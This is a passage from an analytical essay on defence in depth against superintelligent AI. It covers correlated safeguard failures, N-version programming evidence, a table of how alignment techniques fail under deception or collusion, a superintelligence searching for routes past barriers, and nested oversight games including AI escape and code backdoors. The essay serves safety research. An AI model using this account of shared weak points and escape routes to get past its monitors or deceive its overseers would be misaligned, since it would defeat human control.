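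When three layers share one failure in ten, a designer would therefore do better to reduce the sharing than to add a fourth layer of the same kind. Halving the shared fraction, b, to 0.05 lowers the risk from 0.0107 to 0.0059, while a fourth layer lowers it only to 0.0101. Even a weak safeguard that fails half the time helps more than that fourth layer if its failures are unrelated to the others', because it halves the risk to about 0.0054. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable techniques with common ones.

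The floor is fixed partly because the model is simple. It assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, however many there are, but a real one might defeat two and leave a third working. The PDS method, a way of calculating the reliability of safety systems, corrects for this. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a factor that adjusts the shared part according to how many components there are and how many must work. If only half of the causes that defeat two layers also defeated a third, the floor for three layers would be 0.005 instead of 0.01. Adding layers would then keep reducing risk, though much more slowly than the independent model predicts.

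The model also treats the layers as identical, which AI safeguards aren't. Training a system to have good goals and keeping it off the internet are likely to have very different failure rates. For any mix of layers, the chance that they all fail can't be higher than the failure rate of the best one, so a designer with one excellent layer can rely on that limit without knowing b.

### Four ways to survive

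Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the same kind of multiplication to humanity as a whole. They consider four ways that people might survive the next few thousand years of AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
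- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. The three philosophers use "destroyed" to cover extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. They don't count AI merely gaining political control.

They also don't assume that the routes fail independently. Each probability in their calculation is conditional: the chance that one route fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid because they already account for any shared cause. But they are hard to estimate, since someone judging oversight has to imagine that alignment has failed and ask whether the same cause would defeat oversight too.

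Cappelen and colleagues then work out the result for several imagined forecasters. The table shows the chance each forecaster gives each route of succeeding. All the columns except the last come from their paper. The last is the product of only the chance that alignment fails and the chance that oversight fails.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | Destroyed if both plateaus fail |
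|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% | 81% |

The last column is the relevant one for designing safeguards. Two of the four layers are plateaus, which would keep AI from becoming superintelligent, so both have already failed once a superintelligent system exists. Even the strong optimist's risk is then one in a hundred instead of one in ten thousand.

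The paper concludes from the calculation that modest disagreements about each route compound into enormous disagreements about the total risk. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, though the paper applies that ratio to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold. A forecaster who gives each route a 5 to 25 per cent chance of success gets a total risk of about 32 to 81 per cent. The paper gives the lower figure as 24 per cent, apparently because of an arithmetical error.

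Cappelen and colleagues also conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent on any reasonable view. They argue that somebody who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance still leaves a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total below 5 per cent, that person must think alignment or oversight would save humanity at least 75 per cent of the time, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as quite a strong commitment. It looks weaker when divided between the two safeguards, because a 50 per cent chance that alignment succeeds and a 50 per cent chance that oversight works if alignment fails already make 75 per cent. The oversight estimate takes more confidence, because oversight would have to work against a system whose alignment had failed.

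Leonard Dung objects that there may be other ways to survive, such as well-aligned AIs restraining badly aligned ones, and that leaving them out makes the paper's figures an upper bound on the risk. *Responses to Critics* accepts this in principle and welcomes adding a fifth route, but suggests that the paper probably hasn't missed much. A fifth route that worked half the time after the rest had failed would halve every figure in the "Humanity destroyed" column, a large change for the pessimist but a very small one for the strong optimist.

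Multiplying failure rates gives the overall risk only if the safeguards are independent barriers, any one of which can prevent harm, rather than steps that must all succeed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the chance of disaster as p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. After a takeover, things go well only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. These are therefore steps, and p₃ and p₄ cover the ways they could fail. If each failed 10% of the time, a takeover would end badly 19% of the time, whereas two independent barriers with the same failure rate would let harm through 1% of the time. Two forecasters who agree on every probability can therefore reach risk estimates that differ nineteenfold if they disagree about whether one failure is enough to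 cause harm.

### Improving a layer instead of adding one

Multiplication also affects where to spend effort. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe three layers of defence against human extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They write the chance of extinction as c × g × e, where c is the chance that a threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

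Because the three probabilities are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should look for the probability that can be halved the most times for a given budget, and should ignore how many percentage points each measure removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.9, so the total is 0.09. Taking five percentage points off c lowers the total to 0.0675, while taking five points off e lowers it only to 0.085. Halving either one gives 0.045, but halving a probability of 0.9 is usually much harder than halving one of 0.2.

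This is an argument, within limits, for neglecting layers that hardly work. Their example is a large asteroid. Once it has caused a catastrophe, very little could stop that catastrophe from becoming global, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and storing food. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend spending on all three, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. That advice assumes a fairly large budget. A planner with little money may do best to spend all of it on the layer where it reduces risk the most.

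Resilience would probably be one of the weaker layers against a hostile superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that, unlike an asteroid, an agent trying to kill everyone, which might be a machine, could anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. By their reasoning, prevention would then deserve more of the money, unless somebody found a cheap way to make hiding or rebuilding much more likely to succeed.

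They acknowledge that they haven't considered how the layers affect one another, which the halving rule depends on. Suppose three layers each fail one time in ten, and one in ten of those failures hits all three at once. Halving one layer's own failures reduces the total risk by only about 3 per cent, because most of the risk comes from the shared cause. Halving the shared cause nearly halves the total. The rule still holds if the planner treats the shared cause as a separate risk to reduce.

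### Risk that comes round again

So far p has been the chance of failure on one occasion, but a superintelligent system might run for years. If people lose control of it with probability q in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that they still have control after t periods is (1 − q)ᵗ. The control half-life is the time it takes for that chance to fall to a half, which is

t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − q)

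At q = 1 per cent, the half-life is about 69 periods. For small q, it is close to 0.69 divided by q, so making q ten times smaller makes the half-life about ten times longer.

Shared failures set a minimum risk and therefore a maximum half-life. Three independent layers that each fail one time in ten give a half-life of about 690 periods, and a fourth raises it to about 6,900. If one in ten of each layer's failures is shared by all the layers, three layers give about 64 periods, and adding more cannot raise the half-life above about 69.

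How long a system runs matters as much as how many layers of safeguards it has. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites two official US limits: a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and a core damage rate below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. A reactor exactly at its limit would have an even chance of core damage within about 6,900 years. A hundred such reactors would have an even chance of at least one damaged core within about 69 years. AI systems could accumulate risk much faster. If each task carried a one in a million risk of failure, a system doing a million tasks a day would have an even chance of failing at least once within about 17 hours.

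A threshold of one in a million therefore means little without a stated time span. Six independent layers that each fail one time in ten meet the threshold for one period. Keeping the total risk over a thousand periods to one in a million requires a risk of about one in a billion per period, which takes nine such layers.

Cappelen and colleagues' main argument against relying on oversight is repeated exposure to risk. Every method of oversight depends on something fallible, such as a person watching a screen or a switch that might stick. Over thousands of years, they argue, small risks add up unless they are perfectly correlated, so oversight would have to be nearly perfect.

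However, if q started at 1 per cent and halved every period, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent forever. This could happen if AI helped people improve safeguards faster than it became more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new abilities would occasionally get ahead of the safeguards. A few such periods could account for most of the total risk. If 99 years of a century each carried a risk of one in 10,000 and the other year carried 10 per cent, that one year would account for about ten times as much risk as the rest combined. The dispute is about whether safety would improve steadily enough to rule out such years, and no calculation can settle that.

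Correlation between periods lowers long-run risk, whereas correlation between layers raises risk. If a system either has dangerous goals from the start or never will, most of the risk falls early, and the half-life formula overstates the long-run danger. Each year without an incident is then some evidence that the system is safe. This evidence is weaker for a superintelligence than for a reactor, because a superintelligence might cause no incidents while it waits for a better opportunity.

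### Using the models without knowing p or b

Nobody knows p or b for a superintelligence, and both would be hard to measure even if one existed. Being 95 per cent confident that a layer fails at most one time in ten takes 29 trials without a failure, or 174 trials for six layers. Showing directly, with the same confidence, that all six together fail at most one time in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Multiplying the results for the separate layers avoids nearly all of those trials, but only by assuming that the layers fail independently.

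Using an average guess for p also makes the risk look too low. Suppose experts think a superintelligence might defeat each layer either 1 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time, and consider the two equally likely. The average is 25.5 per cent, and six independent layers at that rate would all fail about 3 times in 10,000. But the risk is almost nil in the first case and about 1.6 per cent in the second, which averages 0.8 per cent, or about 28 times as much. Experts who underestimate the system's capability when judging one layer have probably done so for every layer, so uncertainty about its capability acts as a shared cause of failure.

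These models are therefore a poor way to decide how many layers a superintelligence needs. They are more useful for comparing designs, because some comparisons hold over a wide range of guesses. For example, layers beyond the fourth add almost nothing whether the layers share one failure in ten or one in a hundred.

These models can also reveal the assumptions behind a promise of very low risk. A developer might claim that similar layers, each failing one time in ten, together reduce the risk to one in a million. In the beta-factor model, that is true only if fewer than one in 100,000 of each layer's failures are shared, however many layers there are. A regulator could ask the developer for evidence of that.

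## Why safeguards can fail together

A promise of very low risk depends on safeguards failing for unrelated reasons. Software engineers have studied whether separately built protections fail independently, and their best-known experiment found about ten times as many joint failures as would be expected if they did.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

By the early 1980s some engineers protected critical software by having several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer ran every version and took the majority answer. This method, N-version programming, relies on separate authors making different mistakes. Airbus used two versions to control the slats and flaps on the A310's wings, and the Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the versions disagreed. Some enthusiasts thought voting would make up for mediocre versions,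 and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. People who hope to stack many imperfect AI safeguards reason in much the same way.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

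The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, a figure calculated from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight of the 27 failed together on two of those.

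Some programs failed together because the students who wrote them had made the same mistake. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Similar teaching doesn't explain this well, because programs from both universities were among those that failed together. One student with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

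Programs also failed together because of mistakes that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this puzzled them until they realised the failures were linked by what the programs had to compute for a given input. A difficult input could expose a different mistake in each of several programs. Building safeguards differently may therefore not be enough to make them fail independently, because they all still have to deal with the same difficult problem, the superintelligence itself.

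Voting still helped. On average, a group of three versions gave a wrong majority about four times in 100,000, roughly 18 times less often than a single program failed. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk nearly fortyfold.

### How far the result carries

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used students and a small problem, and had included too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that none of their critics' experiments had tested for independence. A team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, later tested for it with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the team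 reached the same conclusion they had.

The NASA report *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* distinguishes physical wear from design faults. Duplicate pumps help because their parts wear out at different times. A program doesn't wear out, but a mistake in its design is there from the start and causes a failure when a particular input triggers it. AI safeguards are mostly software and procedures, so their failures are likely to resemble design faults more than wear.

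More testing may not solve this. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, because test writers and programmers find the same things difficult. Their critics' experiment fits this, although the numbers are tiny. There was one identical pair among the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted, and one among the 11 found afterwards. If the pattern is general, a developer who tests each safeguard thoroughly will lower its failure rate, but the remaining failures will more often be shared.

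The 1986 experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence didn't hold for that program. They said that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions. For AI, the experiment matters because it means that anyone who multiplies safeguards' failure rates has to show that the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show this at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

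The idea is attracting interest again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made them easy to write. Versions from one model would probably share more mistakes than versions from 27 students with different backgrounds. The same concern applies when a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another.

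### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on a full set of AI safeguards. The closest work is a theoretical analysis by Dung and Mai, who took seven techniques for giving an AI system acceptable goals and asked which of seven conditions might make each one fail.

Three of the techniques train a model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI judges them by following written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

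The other four work differently. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers look inside a model for patterns associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, uses the combined result to train a stronger AI, and repeats the process. Scientist AI, which Bengio and his co-authors proposed as a guardrail, is a predictor without goals of its own.

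The conditions are:

- High safety tax: developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs.
- Capability leaps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: the model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares people's goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that ought to check one another work together against people.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training makes the model behave badly in general, as in the insecure-code experiments.
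- Hard checking: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Bad generalisation: the model behaves well in training and dangerously in situations unlike it.

In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique. An asterisk marks an entry that conflicts with another part of their paper.

| Technique | High safety tax | Capability leaps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
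|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes* |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

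The asterisks matter most for the two expensive techniques at the bottom of the table. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write that the AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They mark the effect of capability leaps on Scientist AI as unclear, but in the text they call such leaps a failure mode, because a sufficiently capable system might develop its own goals or manipulate people without having any. If the text is right, four conditions threaten iterated amplification instead of two, and two threaten Scientist AI instead of one. For representation engineering, the error seems to be in the discussion, where they say that bad generalisation doesn't threaten the technique. Their table and detailed analysis both indicate that it does. All three discrepancies appear in Dung and Mai's preprint of October 2025 and in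 the version published at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### Why the cheap techniques share their weaknesses

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap because they fit the way companies already build models. A company first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, then adjusts its behaviour in much shorter stages. All three techniques belong to these later stages, so they inherit any problems from the first. A model that has already learned to deceive can behave well for the raters and keep its goals. Emergent misalignment also seems to begin in the first stage, since researchers have traced it to "evil" personas that models pick up from the original text.

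The three techniques also depend on a judge that can recognise a good answer. RLAIF replaces the human judge with an AI, which allows more answers to be judged, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that it works when the judge is much weaker than the model. Weak-to-strong training is designed for a weak judge, but each generation of models must be able to teach the next, and a large jump in capability between generations could prevent this.

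Five of the seven conditions could therefore defeat all three techniques at once. Neither RLAIF nor weak-to-strong training protects against any condition that RLHF alone doesn't, and RLHF is the only one of the three that collusion can't undermine. If Dung and Mai are right, a developer who uses all three gets not much more protection than one would give.

The techniques that are harder to adopt avoid much of this because they change how a system gets its abilities. Iterated amplification teaches abilities and good behaviour together, with a person involved in each step, and Scientist AI is meant to avoid creating an agent with goals. These changes also make the techniques harder to adopt. Nobody has trained a leading model by iterated amplification, and Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

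Representation engineering is an exception, since it needs few resources and shares few weaknesses with the other safeguards. It is also a later adjustment, but it works on the model's internal patterns, so it doesn't need a judge who understands the answers. Dung and Mai suggest combining it with debate. In their table, the two share only one weakness, bad generalisation. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

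According to the same table, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no weakness, so no single condition would defeat both, but two together could. If companies refused to pay for Scientist AI, nobody would build it, and representation engineering could then fail if the model had learned early to deceive. Both conditions seem plausible.

For a superintelligence, the most important column is the one for Dung and Mai's second condition, which includes extreme capability, because any superintelligence meets it. That puts RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate in doubt together, along with Scientist AI if the text is right and the table is wrong. Of the other two techniques, iterated amplification may not work at that level, because people might be unable to split up tasks so far beyond them. That would leave only representation engineering, and Dung and Mai's belief that it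 would work on arbitrarily capable systems is untested.

### What the table can't settle

The entries are Dung and Mai's own judgements, and they call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They say a technique has a weakness if there is a "non-negligible chance" that it fails under the condition, so "yes" could mean a 5 per cent chance of failure or a 95 per cent one. The table therefore can't be converted into a shared fraction for the beta-factor model. Counting the entries is only a rough guide for the same reason, and because some conditions are much more likely than others.

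In at least one experiment, several safeguards failed together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately gave models a hidden trigger that set off bad behaviour. They then tried three standard remedies, which were RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The trigger still worked after all three were used together. Because the researchers had planted the trigger, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would acquire such behaviour by itself.

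Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, access limits and other measures that contain a badly behaved system, which they think are promising because they work so differently from their seven techniques. Those techniques all try to shape what the system wants, and together they form one barrier, as Bostrom's four methods of motivation selection do. The overlap in the table shows that this barrier is weaker than the number of techniques suggests, but it doesn't show how often containment would fail at the same time as the techniques.

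Foom, a science journalism site, reported that the preprint shows the methods companies use "all tend to fail simultaneously" in certain foreseeable situations, which is stronger than Dung and Mai's own wording. Foom also noted that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all said publicly that they intend to use defence in depth. Dung told the site that there had been little systematic thinking about what this would mean for AI. He was surprised that some of this work had been left to a philosopher and a machine-learning researcher at universities.

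### An opponent that looks for the gap

Everything so far concerns safeguards that fail by accident. Floods aren't aimed at the basement where all the pumps are, and Knight and Leveson tested their programs on a million random inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. In a system of 15 programs that included those eight, only seven would have been right on such an input, so the majority would have been wrong. In random use this might happen once or twice in a million cases, but an attacker who knew about the input could cause it every time.

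A superintelligence with a reason to get past its safeguards would be in the attacker's position. Suppose that three independent barriers each stop nine out of ten methods of escape. A method picked at random gets past all three one time in a thousand, but a system that can think through a thousand unrelated methods and use whichever works has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one. A fourth barrier of the same quality lowers that chance to about 10 per cent, but it rises back to 63 per cent if the system can consider ten thousand methods. Each such barrier divides the risk from accidents by ten, but it protects against a searching opponent by making the search ten times longer, and how much protection that gives depends on how fast the opponent can search.

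Whether the calculation for accidents applies also depends on whether the system can judge a plan without trying it. If it has to test its ideas on the real safeguards, and the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, it may get only one or two tries, and the calculation is roughly right. If it can work out in advance which plan will succeed, the alarm never sounds. People can do this when they know enough about the obstacles they face, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it than any person. That is a reason to want safeguards whose details it can't learn.

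An adversary can look for weaknesses that safeguards share, so the safeguards may fail together more often than the shared fraction in the beta-factor model predicts. Suppose one administrator's account controls the network block, the monitoring program and the off switch. Ordinary mistakes would rarely disable all three through that account, so the three would look nearly independent in a record of past failures, but an intruder would go for the account first.

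Some shared weaknesses lie outside the safeguards. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a case in which people contain a superintelligence but use its inventions. Checking that an invention did only what it was supposed to do would be like trying to understand a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to deceive. The box, the monitor and the off switch could all work perfectly while people built a harmful invention themselves. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that the box can also fail, even against agents far less capable than a superintelligence.

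### Does another layer still help?

People argued about this on an online forum well before there were any such incidents. One participant argued for defence in depth because every layer is fallible and a system is less likely to beat two layers than one, unless the layers always fail together or weaken each other. An opponent accepted the logic but thought the layers would almost certainly fail together, because a mind far beyond ours would find a single point of failure that hadn't occurred to anyone. The first participant objected that this gave the AI magical powers. Any imperfect system of safeguards can be beaten somehow, but that doesn't mean the extra layers add nothing.

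The defender's mathematics is right, provided that adding a layer doesn't change the others. A second layer adds nothing only if every method that defeats the first also defeats the second. That is a strong claim about, say, a missing network connection and a set of good goals. It is easier to believe when both layers depend on the same people, because a system that could persuade an engineer to ignore a warning could perhaps also persuade the engineer to plug in a cable.

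The opponent can have a point even if the safeguards don't always fail together. Suppose a superintelligence would beat one layer 90 per cent of the time and, after beating it, would beat a second 95 per cent of the time. The second layer helps by lowering the risk from 90 per cent to about 86. Both participants could accept those figures and still disagree about whether the second layer was worth having.

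A third participant thought the argument had missed the real question, which was whether any set of layers could make a system with badly designed goals safe enough to build. They found it plausible that none could, but they weren't convinced that good goals would make a system safe enough either, or that anyone knew how to design them.

### Running a system that needs containing

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, argues that the main protection is an AI that doesn't want to hurt people, however much power it has. Boxing and internet restrictions are backstops in case that fails, and he advises designers to begin by imagining that these backstops don't exist. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* treats an AI's thinking as a search for actions and argues that people should not run a search that looks for ways to hurt them. If the AI isn't aligned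 in some area, it shouldn't run searches there at all, and trying to ensure that a harmful search finds nothing is only a fallback.

Yudkowsky's position is compatible with every layer helping. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of having bad goals, and that containment would fail against a system with bad goals one time in five. Containment then cuts the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, which is a large improvement but still a terrible risk. If the chance of bad goals were 1 per cent, the same containment would cut the risk to 0.2 per cent. Containment divides the risk by five in both cases, but only in the second is the result close to a level a regulator might consider.

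Yudkowsky's rule depends on somebody knowing whether the system needs containing. Early deception is one of Dung and Mai's seven conditions because a model with bad goals might pass every test of its goals. A developer who ran only systems that seemed not to need containment, and therefore built none, would have no safeguard left when the tests were wrong. Yudkowsky's rule does keep the backstops. Google DeepMind gives them a much larger part, but only for systems at about the level of top human experts. The two positions conflict mainly over systems between that level and full superintelligence, and nobody has evidence about where in that range containment stops being much use.

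Yudkowsky's approach would also change how the other safeguards fail. Yudkowsky (2017), in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, asks how to keep each proposed measure from setting the system against its operators. For an off switch, he starts by asking how to build an agent that doesn't mind people pressing it. If that worked, the system would have no reason to look for a way around the switch. The switch would have to survive only ordinary faults, which engineers know how to estimate. If it didn't work, the safeguard of good goals would be lost and the system would also have a reason to attack all the others, so bad goals could make the whole set fail together.

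## How the intelligence gap changes the number of oversight steps

People may never be able to tell whether a superintelligence has good goals. A slightly less intelligent system might be able to, but people would first need to know that they could trust it. A weaker system could check that one, and so on down to a system that people can assess directly. Researchers call this chain nested oversight, and Google DeepMind's plan includes a version called bootstrapping. The best number of steps in the chain depends on the capability gap between the system at the top and the overseer at the bottom.

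In 2025, Engels and colleagues mathematically modeled the choice of how many oversight steps to use. They treat each step as a contest between an overseer and a more intelligent system that tries to get past it.

### Rating both sides

The model uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer's rating is O and its opponent's is S, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

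An overseer with the same Elo rating as the system it oversees has a 50 per cent chance of winning a contest between them. An overseer rated 400 points lower has about a 9 per cent chance.

Each AI model has a rating for general ability, and separate ratings for its skill as an overseer and as an opponent in a given kind of contest. Engels and colleagues took the general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They worked out the other ratings by having the models play against each other.

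They also needed a rule linking general ability to skill. Below some minimum ability, g₁, extra intelligence makes no difference, since the average toddler loses every game of chess. Above some higher level, g₂, it again makes no difference, because two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between the two, skill rises in a straight line:

skill = skill at g₁ + α × (g − g₁)

Here g is general ability, and the slope α is the number of points of skill a model gains per extra point of general ability. To test this, Engels and colleagues had language models write programs for a game in which players take turns counting up by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. The programs' ratings were flat, then rose, then levelled off once the models found the winning strategy. The fit was looser among the weaker models.

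Nobody knows whether skill at getting past overseers or skill at overseeing would level off first. If skill at getting past overseers does, intelligence beyond that point makes a superintelligence no harder to oversee. If skill at overseeing does, stronger overseers are no better than weaker ones beyond that point, and a chain of overseers has no advantage over a single step.

### Why adding a step can help

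In a chain of oversight, each system that passes becomes the next overseer. The general gap, g, is how far the last system exceeds the first overseer in general ability. The domain gap, d, is how far the last system's skill at getting past overseers exceeds the first overseer's skill at overseeing. If the chain has n steps of equal size, each overseer checks a system g/n points above it in general ability.

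Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances at each step. When both slopes equal 1, all the steps are equally hard, and the formula is

chance of success = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n)

Unlike an extra barrier, an extra oversight step adds another point where the whole chain can fail, but it can still be worthwhile because it narrows the gap at every other step. In the formula, increasing n lowers the chance of success through the exponent −n and raises it through the term g/n, which shrinks.

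The table shows two cases. In Case A, the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 300. In Case B, the general gap is 1,000 and the domain gap is zero.

| Steps | Case A: each step | Case A: whole chain | Case B: each step | Case B: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 0.151 | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 42.9% | 0.184 | 94.7% | 0.896 |
| 3 | 54.8% | 0.164 | 97.9% | 0.938 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 0.135 | 98.7% | 0.948 |
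| 6 | 66.2% | 0.084 | 99.2% | 0.952 |
| 10 | 70.3% | 0.030 | 99.4% | 0.945 |

Two steps are best in Case A, but the chain still fails more than four times in five. Six steps are best in Case B, and the chain succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. Most of that improvement comes from the second and third steps. A 95 per cent success rate is still poor for something people would do repeatedly, because it gives a control half-life of about 14 runs.

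Oversight works better in Case B, even though its general gap is twice as wide, because the overseer has a larger head start, g − d, which is its advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. In Case A the head start is 200 points, so the overseer beats an equally intelligent opponent about 76 per cent of the time. In Case B it is 1,000 points, and the overseer wins more than 99 per cent of the time. Nested oversight uses this head start again at every step.

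### What happens at the extremes

Engels and colleagues worked out the best number of steps in three special cases, again with both slopes equal to 1.

If getting past the overseer is extremely hard, the best number of steps approaches g × ln 10 / 400, or about one step for every 174 points of general gap. A gap of 1,500 points gives 8.6, which rounds to nine. When failures are rare, the chain's total chance of failure is roughly n times the chance at one step. Adding a step raises n and lowers the chance of failure at each step, but the reduction shrinks as the steps get smaller. The two effects balance at the best number of steps, where the total chance of failure is lowest.

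If oversight is extremely hard, one step is best, because each step is so likely to fail that dividing the intelligence gap can't make up for having more steps that can fail.

One step is also best if the head start is zero. With a gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time, two steps 5.8 per cent and three steps 3.2 per cent. An overseer with no head start never has better than an even chance at any step, however small, so a long chain of steps is almost certain to fail.

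Surprisingly, a wider general gap makes oversight easier in the model if the domain gap stays the same. The weaker systems along the chain are then easier to oversee, which increases the head start. But this describes a system that becomes more intelligent without becoming any better at getting past overseers.

If a developer's systems keep improving while its head start stays fixed, the gap widens and the best chance of successful oversight falls. By the same formula, a head start of 200 points gives a best chance of 18 per cent at a gap of 500, 3.4 per cent at 1,000 and about 0.1 per cent at 2,000, while the best number of steps rises from two to four to eight. With a head start of 1,000 points, widening the gap from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the best chance only from 95 to 91 per cent, with about twice as many steps. A wider gap therefore calls for more steps, but the extra steps only partly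 make up for it.

The slopes probably aren't equal in practice. The last steps are the hardest if opponents gain more skill from intelligence than overseers do, and the first steps are the hardest if overseers gain more. Engels and colleagues tried several combinations of slopes and found similar patterns, except that the point beyond which one step is best depends on the average of the two slopes.

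### Four games between language models

To estimate real slopes, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly in the mafia. Debate is the safety technique of the same name, with a model as the judge instead of a person. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the events and decides who won.

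They fitted lines to the results, put them into the model and chose the best number of steps for each game. The last column gives the estimated success of the whole chain when the general gap is 400 points.

| Game | Effect of more intelligence on the overseer | Effect of more intelligence on its opponent | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Large improvement | Smaller improvement | 13.5% |
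| Debate | Improvement | Little change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Slight improvement | Large improvement | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improvement | Little change | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, at 51.7 per cent, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win. Success generally falls further as the intelligence gap widens.

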